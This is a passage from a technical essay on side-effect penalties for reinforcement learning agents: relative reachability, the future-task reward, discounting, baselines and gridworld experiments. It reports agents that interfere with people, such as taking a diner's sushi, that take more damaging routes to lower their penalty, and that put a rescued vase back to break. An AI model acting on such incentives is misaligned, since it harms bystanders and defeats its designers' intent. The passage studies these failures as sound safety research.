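$$\lim_{\gamma_r \to 1}\, \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right] = \max_\pi P\big(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty\big)$$

For a single policy, a journey that reaches the goal after $N$ steps contributes $γ_r^N$, which approaches 1 as $γ_r$ approaches 1, while a journey that never arrives always contributes 0. The policy's expected contribution therefore approaches its probability of reaching the goal.

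The proof also has to account for the maximum over policies, since the best policy can change as γ_r rises. Suppose a robot can mend a vase in two ways. Quick glue takes two steps but works only half the time, and a failure ruins the vase for good. A careful repair takes twenty steps and always works. At γ_r = 0.9, quick glue gives the higher reachability, 0.41 against 0.12. At γ_r = 0.99, the careful repair is better, with 0.82 against 0.49, and its reachability approaches 1 as γ_r approaches 1.

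We can also interpret γ_r as setting a random deadline. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) does this for a general control problem. If the deadline has a probability of 1 − γ_r of falling before each step, the agent completes $N$ steps in time with probability $γ_r^N$. Suppose someone asks the agent to reach a state, with every state equally likely to be requested. In a deterministic environment, relative reachability is then the probability that the agent could have met the deadline from the baseline but would now miss it. The deadline allows nine steps on average at γ_r = 0.9 and ninety-nine at γ_r = 0.99, and there is no deadline at γ_r = 1.

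### A corridor with a one-way door

An agent is in a corridor of sixteen cells in a single line, with a door somewhere across it. Only the agent's position can change, so there are sixteen states. The agent starts in the cell next to the door, and the baseline is staying there. It then steps through the door, which doesn't open from the other side.

Suppose first that this leaves four cells behind the agent, including the one it was standing in. Without discounting, it has lost four states out of sixteen, so the penalty before multiplying by β is 4/16 = 0.25. With γ_r = 0.9, the four cells had reachabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 from the baseline, and all four are now 0:

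$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729}{16} = \frac{3.439}{16} \approx 0.215$$

The agent is now one step closer to each of the twelve cells ahead, but relative reachability ignores gains.

If the door stands further along the corridor and twelve cells lie behind the agent, the undiscounted penalty is 12/16 = 0.75. The discounted one is

$$\frac{1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{11}}{16} = \frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{1 - 0.9^{12}}{1 - 0.9} = \frac{7.176}{16} \approx 0.448$$

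The agent has abandoned three times as many cells, but the discounted penalty has only about doubled. The twelfth cell was eleven steps away, so it adds 0.31 of a state to the total, while the cell next to the door adds one full state.

Now let the door work both ways, with four cells behind the agent again. Every cell is still reachable, so the undiscounted penalty is 0. With discounting, each of the four cells is one step further away than it was:

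$$\frac{(1-0.9) + (0.9-0.81) + (0.81-0.729) + (0.729-0.6561)}{16} = \frac{0.3439}{16} \approx 0.0215$$

| Door | Cells behind the agent | Penalty at γ_r = 1 | Penalty at γ_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | 4 | 0.25 | 0.215 |
| One-way | 12 | 0.75 | 0.448 |
| Two-way | 4 | 0 | 0.0215 |

### How much a large room can count

However many cells the agent leaves behind in the corridor, their discounted loss before division by |S| cannot exceed

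$$1 + \gamma_r + \gamma_r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma_r}$$

which is 10 states at γ_r = 0.9. In a corridor of a thousand cells, abandoning four costs 0.0034 and abandoning five hundred costs 0.01. Without discounting, the second penalty would be 125 times the first, but here it is about three times. Raising γ_r to 0.99 raises the limit to 100 states.

The limit of 10 applies when there is only one cell at each distance. In an open room, with the door in the middle of one wall and the agent moving one square at a time, there can be $2k+1$ cells $k$ steps away. At γ_r = 0.9, their total discounted reachability approaches 190 as the room grows. Because the total still has a fixed limit, the far corners of a large enough room add very little to it.

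Movable or breakable objects add many more states, and most of those are far away too. Consider again a room with $n$ intact vases, and suppose that breaking any one of them takes a single step. If the agent breaks one, it loses every state in which that vase is whole. Each of the other vases multiplies the reachability of such a state by 1 if it is whole and by γ_r if it is broken, so the penalty is

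$$d = \frac{(1+\gamma_r)^{n-1}}{2^n}$$

At γ_r = 0.9, the penalty is 0.475 with two vases, as in the earlier table, but only 0.003 with a hundred. It shrinks because most arrangements of a hundred vases have about half of them broken, and the agent would need about fifty steps to bring one about. Dividing by |S| was meant to let the designer use the same β for every size of room. This works without discounting, but at γ_r = 0.9 the designer needs a β more than a hundred times larger to protect the same vase in the fuller room. The problem is much milder at γ_r = 0.99, where the penalty with a hundred vases is 0.30.

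### When a delay counts as a loss

Undiscounted relative reachability penalizes only irreversible changes, which can be too lenient, since a vase that takes a thousand steps to mend would count as undamaged. With discounting, a change that adds $m$ steps to every route back receives a fraction $1 - γ_r^m$ of the penalty for a permanent loss. At γ_r = 0.9, that fraction is 10% for one extra step, 52% for seven and 90% for twenty-two. At γ_r = 0.99, it is only 20% for twenty-two. A designer who chooses γ_r is therefore deciding how long people would be willing to wait, and a value that suits moving a chair may not suit rebuilding a wall.

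If γ_r is too low, the penalty can stop protecting things at all. An appendix to the 2018 paper has a tiny version of the room with a vase, in which the agent can go straight to the goal and break the vase, or take one extra step at a cost of $m$. Using unnormalized sums, Krakovna and colleagues find a total penalty of β(1 + γ_r + γ_r²) for the direct route and 2β(1 − γ_r²) for the detour. The careful agent also pays something, because walking away from its starting point takes it further from some states. It prefers the detour when

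$$\beta\,(3\gamma_r^2 + \gamma_r - 1) > m$$

At γ_r = 0.9, the bracket is 2.33, so any β above $m/2.33$ makes the detour better than breaking the vase, although a very large β makes the agent do nothing. When γ_r is below about 0.43, the bracket is negative, and no β makes the detour better.

Discounting can also reward the agent for moving when its task doesn't require it. In the sixteen-cell corridor with the door removed, the average reachability of all cells is 0.68 from a middle cell and 0.51 from either end, again with a discount of 0.9. Without a reference agent, the future-task reward would therefore reward an agent for moving to the middle, even if it had no task there. With a reference agent that stays put, moving to the middle brings no extra reward. Relative reachability has a related problem in the conveyor belt example. Krakovna explained on AXRP that discounting can lead an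 agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt because the broken state has become slightly harder to reach.

### The incentive to finish quickly

Shah noticed a separate effect of the task discount when he compared relative reachability with the future-task reward. Relative reachability subtracts β times the deviation at every step, including the last. The future-task reward weights the same deviation by only β(1 − γ) until the task ends, and then by β.

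Shah compared the two by spreading the final term over time. A single amount $X$ at the end is equivalent to $(1-γ)X$ at every step from then on, because the discounted amounts add up to $X$. Written this way, relative reachability has a weight of β per step before the task ends and β(1 − γ) per step afterwards. At γ = 0.99, the weight falls to a hundredth of its earlier value as soon as the agent finishes. An agent that has already lost access to some states can therefore reduce its total penalty by finishing sooner, even if doing so doesn't increase its task reward.

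This can make the more damaging route the cheaper one. Suppose the agent has gone through the one-way door and left four of the sixteen cells behind. Let γ_r be 1, so that its deviation stays at 0.25 wherever it walks on the far side, and let γ be 0.99. It can reach the goal in ten more steps without further damage. It can also take a one-way passage that gets there in three but immediately cuts off four more cells, which raises the deviation to 0.5. Counting the current step and the last one, the total penalties are

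$$0.25\,\beta \sum_{t=0}^{10} 0.99^t \approx 2.62\,\beta \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.5\,\beta \sum_{t=0}^{3} 0.99^t \approx 1.97\,\beta$$

The agent would take the passage to lower its penalty, even though it ends up losing twice as much. Changing β doesn't help, because β multiplies both totals.

The factor 1 − γ in the future-task reward removes this incentive, because the weights always add up to 1. The same deviations would give a penalty of 0.25β on the slow route and 0.5β on the fast one. The agent may still hurry because finishing the task early yields more reward, but the penalty no longer adds to that incentive.

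The factor also keeps the penalty for temporary damage small. If the agent blocks a doorway for the first ten steps of its task and then clears it, the weights for those steps add up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.096. The penalty is therefore less than a tenth of what it would be for a permanent blockage. This fits the argument from future tasks, since 0.096 is the probability that the current task would have ended while the doorway was blocked. Relative reachability would apply the full β at each of the ten steps.

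### Costs other than time

Discounting accounts for how long it takes to reach a state but not for negative rewards received on the way, which is why Krakovna and colleagues proposed the extra term for them. In the corridor, suppose the robot can go back through the door, but doing so damages it and gives a reward of −40. Going back still takes one step, so the penalty for leaving is 0.0215, the same as for a harmless door. If going back were harmless but took twenty-two extra steps, the penalty would be nine times as high.

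The proposed term would account for the −40 because it is already in the reward function. It would not account for losses that matter only to whoever sets the next task, unless the designer had included those in the reward function too. Some of these losses do show up in the states. If a robot can replace a broken vase in one step by ordering another, discounted reachability treats the breakage as little more than a short delay, whatever the new vase costs. But if each state's description includes the owner's bank balance, the robot can no longer reach the states with an intact vase and the money unspent, and the penalty counts them as lost.

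## What do agents trained this way do about vases and boxes?

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on small gridworlds, with relative reachability in 2019 and with the future-task reward in 2020. In three of their layouts, nothing except the agent moves on its own, so the agent causes any damage. In these layouts, agents that computed the penalty exactly went around the vase and kept the boxes movable. Agents that estimated the penalty with a neural network made mistakes, especially in more complicated layouts.

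### Two ways of choosing β

All the agents used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total reward that will follow each action in each state and revises these estimates from experience. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues stored the estimates in a table and trained each agent for 10,000 episodes. The agent began by acting at random, did so less and less over the first 9,000 episodes, and followed its best estimates for the last 1,000. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

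The agent also had to learn which states it could reach from each state. It began by treating every state as reachable only from itself. Each time it took a step, it checked whether that step completed a shorter route between any two states it knew, and updated their reachability if so. This method assumes that every action has only one possible outcome.

Krakovna and colleagues chose β using a second score, hidden from the agent, that measured whether it had done its task safely. For each penalty and gridworld, they tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest hidden score over the last 100 episodes. The results therefore show only whether any of the eight values works for a given penalty. A designer outside the laboratory couldn't find that value this way, because anyone who could already score safety could put that score in the reward.

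In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or at least 90% of it for agents with a neural network. This rule uses only the task reward, so a designer could follow it without knowing what the agent might damage. A success in 2020 is therefore better evidence that the method would work for someone who had not foreseen the side effect. The designer would still have to train an agent at each value, which is harmless in a gridworld but might not be elsewhere.

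The 2020 results are averages over the last 1,000 episodes, with 10 seeds for the exact agents and 50 for the neural ones. Training lasted 50,000 episodes on most boards. The agents estimated the future-task reward from a sample of ten goal states instead of summing over all of them. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode.

| Added reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, two boxes | Soko-coin, three boxes |
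|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future task, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future task, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Krakovna and colleagues computed the best possible policy for each agent's reward and confirmed that the exact agents had all learned it. The zeros therefore come from the reward itself rather than from lucky training. Adding a baseline made no difference on these boards, since nothing changes while the agent stands still. It did matter in a fifth gridworld, where a plate of sushi moves towards a diner.

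### The vase in the path

This gridworld reproduces the standard example, with a vase on the shortest path to the goal. (The 2019 paper also has a gridworld called Vase, but that vase is on a conveyor belt and tests the choice of baseline.)

Suppose the board has twenty squares, one of which holds the vase. The agent can stand on the other nineteen while the vase is intact and on all twenty once it is broken, which makes 39 states. Breaking the vase makes 19 of them, just under half, unreachable. Even with β = 0.3, the lowest value in the 2020 search, this would lower the future-task reward by roughly 0.15. At γ = 0.99, a two-step detour lowers the value of a goal reward of 1 by only about 0.02, so the agent goes around the vase. It would do the same under almost any weighting that gave states with an intact vase a reasonable share of the weight.

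The reversibility reward works here too, so this layout can't show whether counting every state is better than counting only the first one.

### The box and the corner

In the box gridworld from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The agent can push the box but can't pull it. If it takes the shortest route, it pushes the box down into a corner and can't get it out. If it takes a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where it can still get behind the box and push it back.

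Here is a layout of this kind, with the agent at A, the box at B, the goal at G and walls marked #:

```
# # # # # #
# . A # # #
# . B . . #
# # . . . #
# # # . G #
# # # # # #
```

Pushing the box down gets the agent to the goal in five steps. Going round to the left and pushing the box right takes seven. Both routes reduce the reachability of the starting state to 0, so the reversibility reward gives the agent no reason to take the longer one. After pushing the box right, the agent can push it back, but this doesn't restore the starting state because a state includes the agent's position, and the agent is then on the wrong side of the box.

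Counting all the states the agent can reach distinguishes the two routes. From the start, the agent can reach 60 combinations of its own position and the box's. If it pushes the box into the corner, only the agent can still move, and 10 combinations remain. If it pushes the box right instead, it can still get the box to five squares, and 47 combinations remain.

| | States still reachable | Relative reachability penalty (γ_r = 1) | Loss of reachability of the starting state |
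|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushed down | 10 | 50/60 ≈ 0.83 | 1 |
| Box pushed right | 47 | 13/60 ≈ 0.22 | 1 |

In the 2019 test, the goal gave a reward of 50 and each step subtracted 1, so taking two extra steps lowers the total reward by 2. If the penalty applies once at the end, as in the earlier examples, any β above about 3.2 makes the longer route better in this layout.

Krakovna and colleagues scaled the hidden score so that taking the safe route got 1 and pushing the box into the corner got 0. Unreachability, which is the reversibility reward written as a penalty, scored 0 with all three baselines. Relative reachability scored close to 1 with all three. This agrees with the 2020 results in the table, where the reversibility agent pushed the box into the corner every time and the exact future-task agent never did.

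Neither formula specifies that corners are bad. The agent avoids the corner because the box has more possible positions elsewhere. However, this success does not depend on the weights being equal. In the layout above, pushing the box right loses the 10 states with the box in the corner, and pushing it down loses 47 others. (Both routes lose the remaining three, in which the agent is still on its original side of the unmoved box.) If we ignore the two extra steps, the weights would favor the corner only if people were more likely to want the box there than in all its other positions combined. Attainable utility, which averages over reward functions instead of states, also did nearly perfectly. The box test supports counting many states over counting one, but neither paper compares equal weights with unequal ones, so the test doesn't show how to weight them.

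### Boxes and coins

Soko-coin is based on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A board has two boxes and two coins, or three of each, and every coin gives a reward of 1. The boxes are in the agent's way, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing the boxes into positions it can't undo, such as against a wall.

Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the reversibility agent lost its added reward when it collected the first coin. It then treated the boxes as an agent with no added reward did, causing two side effects on the smaller board and three on the larger. The exact future-task agent went around the boxes on the smaller board, because many of the possible goals require moving them.

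Equal weighting also penalizes the agent for collecting the coins, though. Half of all states have a given coin still in place, and the agent can no longer reach those states once it takes the coin. After it collects two coins, only about a quarter of the states are still reachable, and after three only an eighth, so the penalty that protects the boxes is smaller. The penalty levels off in the same way as vases break, but here the task requires the earlier losses. The remaining quarter was enough to protect two boxes. The exact method could not run with three boxes, so it is not known whether an eighth would have been enough.

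Memory runs out because the exact method needs a value for every pair of states. On a board with only ten free squares, two boxes, two coins and the agent can be arranged in up to 1,440 ways. With three boxes and three coins, there are up to 6,720 arrangements, so the number of values rises from about 2 million to about 45 million.

### Estimating reachability with a network

The neural agents avoided this table by using a universal value function approximator, a network that estimates the value of trying to reach a given goal from a given state. One small subnetwork turns the state into five numbers, and another turns the goal into five more. The network multiplies each pair of corresponding numbers, adds up the products and maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1.

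After each move, the agent updated the network's estimates for ten goals drawn from a store of 100 states it had met. When it met a state that wasn't in the store, that state had a 1% chance of replacing a randomly chosen one. The training goals were therefore not uniform over all states, since states the agent visited often were more likely to enter the store and states it never visited couldn't. As the agent explored less and repeated the same few routes, the store probably filled with states along those routes. A hundred states may be most of those possible on a board with one vase, but they are only a small fraction of those possible on a board with three boxes and three coins. For all other goals, the network had to generalize from the ones it had been trained on.

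These agents caused far fewer side effects than agents with no added reward, but the gap narrowed as the boards became more complicated. They caused 12% as many on the vase board, 22% on the box board, 27% with two boxes and coins, and 35% with three. Krakovna and colleagues describe the method as less reliable but somewhat promising for scaling up.

Besides the network, other differences between the neural and exact agents may have contributed to the damage. The neural agents had a lower discount factor, so each step of a detour reduced the value of future reward by about 5% instead of 1%. Their β only had to preserve 90% of the task reward. On the two-box board, they trained for 100,000 episodes, while the exact agents trained for a million. Changing one of these at a time could show how much of the damage came from the choice of goals.

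### Larger environments

These early results come from very small worlds, and nobody appears to have since tested an equally weighted penalty on state reachability in a much larger one. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a harder set of test environments, said that relative reachability and attainable utility both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors, so one careless step can set off a long chain of changes.

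The best-known attempt at that scale used attainable utility. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) note that estimating reachability for every pair of states scales badly. SafeLife has billions of states, and so at least $10^{18}$ pairs. They therefore replaced the average over many goals with a single reward function, produced by a network that compresses what the agent sees into one number. The penalty was the change in how well the agent could do on that reward.

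Turner and colleagues measured side effects by how far the agent disturbed patterns of green cells unrelated to its task. Their penalized agent caused 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% as much disturbance on four kinds of task as an agent trained without a penalty. On the task with the 39% result, it also earned 11% more reward. They suspect that one reward function is enough because destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder at once, which would mean that the exact weights on those goals matter little. But the choice of goal does seem to matter, because the penalty did little on three of the four tasks when they replaced the learned reward function with a random one.

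More recent tests have gone back to small boards. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-by-five grid where an agent can reach its goal sooner by smashing a water vat. The penalty averages the agent's losses over random reward functions. Every state and action gets its reward from the same uniform distribution, so the method favors no state in advance. In the simplest layout, 99.5% of vats survived with the penalty and 3.8% without it. In another layout, the figures were 67% and 50%. *Learning to Undo* (2025) penalizes actions based on their estimated reversibility, but it still keeps the estimates in a table with an entry for every state and action.

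For agents built on language models, researchers have so far used reachability to classify and test actions, not as a training penalty. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) cites relative reachability as a precedent but doesn't compute it. It sorts 536 software tools into five classes by whether someone could undo their effects, and a program then asks for approval before an agent uses the riskier ones. These labels are hard to settle. When Sufi reviewed a sample with the help of an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and most of the others were stricter.

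In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 mistakes made by such agents, including a duplicate payment, and checked whether any sequence of permitted actions could correct each one. They found a working correction for 57, proved that 15 were impossible to correct, and could not decide the other 57. Reachability would be hard to compute here even for one goal state per mistake, let alone for every possible goal state.

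Dokme and colleagues' results also show how far reachability can differ from what an agent will do. Reachability assumes the best available policy, which an agent may not find. They had 12 language models continue from the mistakes, with four levels of help ranging from none to repair guidance. For 12 of the 57 mistakes with a known correction, no model made the correction at any level of help.

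## Why does the agent interfere with others, and how does a baseline stop it?

On the boards with vases, boxes and coins, only the agent changes anything. In most real places, other people also make states unreachable, often through ordinary acts such as eating lunch. An agent rewarded for keeping states reachable then has a reason to stop them. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*, meaning any departure from the default course of action for a purpose other than the task.

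### The sushi restaurant

They test for interference in a gridworld where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi. The belt moves the dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats the sushi when it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, which is unrelated to the sushi. In the code for *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the dish moves like the box in the earlier test, so the agent can push it off the belt by walking into it.

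Equal weighting gives the agent a strong reason to interfere. In a room of 25 squares, with the person occupying one, the dish can be on any of the other 24 and the agent on any of the remaining 23, which makes 552 states. Once the person has eaten the dish, only the agent's position can vary, which adds 24 more. If the agent lets the person eat, it can reach only those 24 states, about 4% of the 576 possible goals. If the agent pushes the dish off the belt to a spot where it can push the dish again, it can still reach many of the other states. It can also reach the 24 by pushing the dish back onto the belt later.

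In the 2020 tests, the agent could reach the goal fastest without taking the dish, so taking it made the trip longer. The table shows how often each agent interfered.

| Added reward | Interference per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Reversibility | 0 |
| Future task without a baseline, exact | 1 |
| Future task with a baseline, exact | 0 |
| Future task without a baseline, neural network | 0.64 |
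| Future task with a baseline, neural network | 0.05 |

Without a baseline, the exact agent took the sushi in every episode. The rule for choosing β could not have prevented this, because an agent that takes the sushi on its way still earns its full task reward.

The neural agent left the dish alone more often, probably because its estimates of reachability were less accurate and its lower discount factor reduced the value of longer routes, not because its reward was better. Errors in the estimates may also explain why it still interfered occasionally even when a baseline was used.

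When the baseline is doing nothing, the agent gets no reward for saving the dish, because the reference agent can't complete any task that needs it. One NeurIPS reviewer wrote that the agent then preserves only the options that "would have been available". The agent estimated what would have happened from its own experience of doing nothing in each state. If it had never tried doing nothing in a state, it assumed that the state would stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues got similar results with an exact model of inaction.

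Relative reachability already includes a baseline, but with the wrong one the agent still interferes. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2019 tests, agents using the starting-state baseline took the dish and scored 0 on the hidden measure of safety. The dish is on the belt at the start, so this baseline penalizes the agent when the person eats the sushi, as if the agent had thrown it away. Agents using either inaction baseline scored close to 1. (The two differ in how they handle offsetting and delayed effects, which don't arise here.) Agents with no penalty scored 0.8. The route that moves the dish is as short as the one that doesn't, so they presumably moved it sometimes by chance.

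*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a 2019 post summarizing this work, reports the same result for attainable utility, the related penalty based on reward functions. An agent with that penalty also took the dish under the starting-state baseline and left it under the others. Interference therefore isn't specific to counting states, and changing what the penalty measures would not necessarily remove it.

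An inaction baseline removes the agent's incentive to take the dish, but doesn't always penalize the agent for doing so. In the first version of the restaurant, from 2018, agents with undiscounted relative reachability and an inaction baseline occasionally pushed the dish off the belt by accident and left it there. They could still push it back and let the person eat, so every state reachable from the baseline was still reachable, and the penalty was zero. Krakovna and colleagues expected that discounting, or a goal away from the belt, would prevent this.

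### Why the reversibility reward left the dish alone

The reversibility reward also scored 0 for interference in 2020, but this was because it had no effect on the agent's behavior, not because it discouraged interference. In the starting state, the dish is at the beginning of the belt and the agent is in its original square. The belt moves as soon as the agent acts, so the agent can never restore both positions, even if it rescues the dish. The reversibility reward is therefore 0 whatever the agent does, and the agent goes straight to the goal.

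The 2019 post says that the reversibility penalty avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason". Krakovna told AXRP that she would have expected this agent to take the sushi, and that its good behavior was an artifact of the gridworld. Her other example in the interview, a person about to eat a sandwich, shows an incentive to interfere that the gridworld doesn't reveal. Once the person eats the sandwich, the starting state can't be reached again, but if the agent takes it from the table first, it can put it back later. The reversibility reward would therefore favor taking the sandwich.

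In the 2018 tests, the reversibility agent did take the sushi, according to Krakovna's plain-language account. That version had no goal square and gave the agent no reward, which caused convergence problems, according to the 2019 post. Adding a goal solved them. The later result is therefore probably more reliable, but it shows only that the reversibility reward is harmless when the starting state is already unreachable.

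### A test for interference incentives

For some time, Krakovna said on AXRP, she could explain interference only by giving examples. The 2020 paper turns the idea into a formal test. It sets the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent can earn only the added reward $r_{\text{aux}}$. A policy π then has the value

$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^T\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_T)\right]$$

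Let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The added reward creates an *interference incentive* if there is any policy π for which

$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent with no task has no good reason to depart from the baseline policy, so if it can get more reward by departing, the added reward must be the cause. This test checks only for an incentive to interfere. An agent may fail it and still behave well because its task offers more reward than interfering would.

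The definition of an interference incentive does not depend on whether people are affected or harm is done. An agent has one if it walks to the middle of an empty corridor because more cells are close by, or if it catches a falling vase to keep states with an intact vase reachable. A reward that creates no interference incentive therefore gives the agent no reason to prevent accidents it did not cause.

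Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), replied in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* to a reader who felt that letting someone die should count for something. She wrote that the baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen. If someone would have died even if the agent had never been switched on, the death is not part of the agent's impact. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input specific to the environment, which these methods try to avoid. A designer who wants the agent to rescue people has to reward that as part of the task.

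### An example with two states

The smallest example in the paper has two states, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The agent starts in $x_0$, where action $a$ leads to $x_1$ and action $b$ keeps it in $x_0$. It cannot return from $x_1$ to $x_0$. The baseline policy always chooses $a$. In the restaurant example, $x_0$ is the room before the meal, $x_1$ is the room after it, $a$ is standing by, and $b$ is holding the dish back.

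Let $F(0)$ and $F(1)$ be the probabilities that the future goal is $x_0$ or $x_1$. From $x_0$, the agent is already at the first goal and one step from the second. From $x_1$, it is at the second goal and can never reach the first. Without a reference agent, the added reward per step is therefore

$$r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) = \beta(1-\gamma)\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big), \qquad r_{\text{aux}}(x_1) = \beta(1-\gamma)F(1)$$

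Both policies start in $x_0$ and earn the same amount there, so only the later steps matter. Their discount factors add up to $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which cancels the factor $1-\gamma$. Standing by earns $\gamma\beta F(1)$ from then on, and holding the dish back earns $\gamma\beta(F(0) + \gamma F(1))$. Interference pays when

$$F(0) + \gamma F(1) > F(1), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$$

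With equal weights, both probabilities are 1/2 and the condition holds for every γ between 0 and 1. Holding the dish back keeps both goals available and delays only the second, by one step. At γ = 0.99, the agent earns 0.985β after the first step this way, about twice the 0.495β it would earn by standing by.

Unequal weights would rarely help. At γ = 0.99, the incentive disappears only if the room after the meal is at least 100 times as likely to be the goal as the room before it. People in restaurants nearly always want the food eaten, so a designer might give that outcome a weight of 98%. The agent would still take the dish, because 98 to 2 is only 49 to 1. At γ = 0.9, a ratio of 10 to 1 would be enough, but lowering γ that far also makes the agent more short-sighted about its task.

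Adding the reference agent changes the result without any change to the weights. From the first step on, the reference agent is in $x_1$ and can never get back to $x_0$, so the goal $x_0$ is worth nothing to either policy. The goal $x_1$ is worth 1 per unit of weight to an agent that is already there, but only γ to one that is still in $x_0$. Holding the dish back now earns slightly less than standing by:

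| Added reward after the first step (γ = 0.99, equal weights) | Standing by | Holding the dish back |
|---|---|---|
| Without a reference agent | 0.495β | 0.985β |
| With a reference agent | 0.495β | 0.490β |

### The proof for deterministic worlds

Krakovna and colleagues prove that the same is true in any deterministic environment: no policy earns more of the added reward than the baseline policy does. Suppose that the agent has followed some policy π for $T$ steps. Let $n_{i,T}$ be the number of further steps it would need to reach goal $i$, and let $n'_{i,T}$ be the number the reference agent would need. Then

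$$
\begin{aligned}
W_\pi(s_0) &= \beta(1-\gamma) \sum_i F(i) \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,T+\max(n_{i,T},\, n'_{i,T})} \\
&\le \beta(1-\gamma) \sum_i F(i) \sum_{T=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,T+n'_{i,T}} \\
&= W_{\pi'}(s_0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the added reward, which the agent receives for each goal when the slower of the two agents reaches it. The slower agent can't arrive before the reference agent does. Since γ is less than 1, later rewards are discounted more, so replacing the maximum with the reference agent's own time cannot lower the total, which gives the second line. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent and takes exactly as long to reach any goal, so the second line equals the added reward under the baseline policy.

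The argument applies to each goal separately, so it holds for any distribution $F$. A designer can weight some goals more than others without reintroducing interference.

The proof has a gap, though. It weights every step by $1-\gamma$, but the added reward has a weight of 1 when the agent reaches a terminal state. Suppose that every goal is reachable until the person eats at step 4, that only half are reachable afterwards, and that distances don't matter. At γ = 0.99, an agent that does nothing earns 0.52β in total. An agent that ends its task at step 3 earns β, because its reward is then based on a state in which every goal is still reachable. This is an interference incentive by the formal definition, but it is harmless in the restaurant because it only gives the agent another reason to go straight to the goal.

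### What goes wrong when chance is involved

Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that the approach works only in deterministic environments. The method can still compute a reward when outcomes are random, but the proof no longer applies.

Suppose that a goal lies beyond a doorway where a colleague sometimes stands. The trip takes one step if the way is clear and three if it isn't, with equal odds, and γ is 0.9. The agent has followed the baseline policy, so it and the reference agent are in the same state, but the method simulates their trips independently. Both take one step only a quarter of the time. Otherwise at least one of them takes three, and the other has to wait. The goal is worth

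$$0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.729 \approx 0.772$$

Now suppose that the agent could lock the colleague out, so that its own trip always takes one step. The reference agent still faces the original odds, and the goal is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.729 = 0.8145$$

So the agent gains by locking the door. The inequality in the proof still holds, because 0.8145 is the most that any policy can earn here. But the proof fails at its last line, because the baseline policy does not earn this maximum. Two agents in the same state can now take different times to reach the same goal, and the wait reduces what the baseline policy earns. Relative reachability avoids this particular problem because it compares expected values. Both agents have a reachability of 0.8145 if the door stays unlocked, so the penalty is already zero and locking the door gains nothing.

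Chance can also affect the baseline state. In an example from the 2020 paper, the baseline policy is to stay in one spot in a room. A visitor comes in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%.

The agent can gain by interfering if the method simulates the baseline separately from the agent's actual experience. Suppose the vase is the only thing that can change, there is no discounting, and the two possible goals, a whole vase and a broken one, are equally likely. If the agent does nothing, its vase and the reference agent's vase each survive 90% of the time. Both survive 81% of the time, so the future task is worth 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.905. If the agent stops the visitor from knocking over its vase, only the reference agent's vase can break, and the value rises to 0.95. Interfering gains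 the agent 0.045β.

Relative reachability gives the agent the same incentive here. If the agent doesn't intervene, it can no longer reach half the states whenever the visitor breaks its vase but not the one in the baseline. This happens 9% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.045β, and the agent can avoid it by stopping the visitor.

Krakovna and colleagues propose comparing the agent with a reference agent that faces the same chance events. In a simulator, a designer can do this by fixing the *random seed*, the number from which the program generates those events. With the same seed, a visitor who is going to knock over the agent's vase also knocks over the reference agent's. Standing by is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95, the same as interfering. In the doorway example, the two trips always take the same time, so the baseline policy earns the full 0.8145. Fixing the seed makes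 the environment deterministic, so the original proof applies. The refined definition therefore requires the baseline policy to be the best one for each seed, not just on average.

Outside a simulator, nobody can set the random seed, so a robot that finds the vase broken would have to work out whether this particular visitor would have broken it had the robot stayed still. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this in practice and leave random environments for later work.

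Fixing the seed also helps less when other people react to the agent. A visitor who steps aside to let the robot pass may miss the vase, or hit a different one, even if every chance event is the same. Lindner and colleagues describe a more general form of this problem in environments that are very sensitive to the agent's actions. Almost any action then leads to a state that differs from the baseline in many ways, so the penalty discourages the agent from acting at all. If the designer lowers the penalty weight until the agent acts, real damage can pass unnoticed among the harmless differences. In Lindner and colleagues' example, it usually doesn't matter if a robot alters the weather slightly by moving around, but it would matter if it caused a hurricane. The problem is worse for agents that predict the consequences of their actions in detail, because they foresee more of these differences.

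## Which baseline should the agent be compared with?

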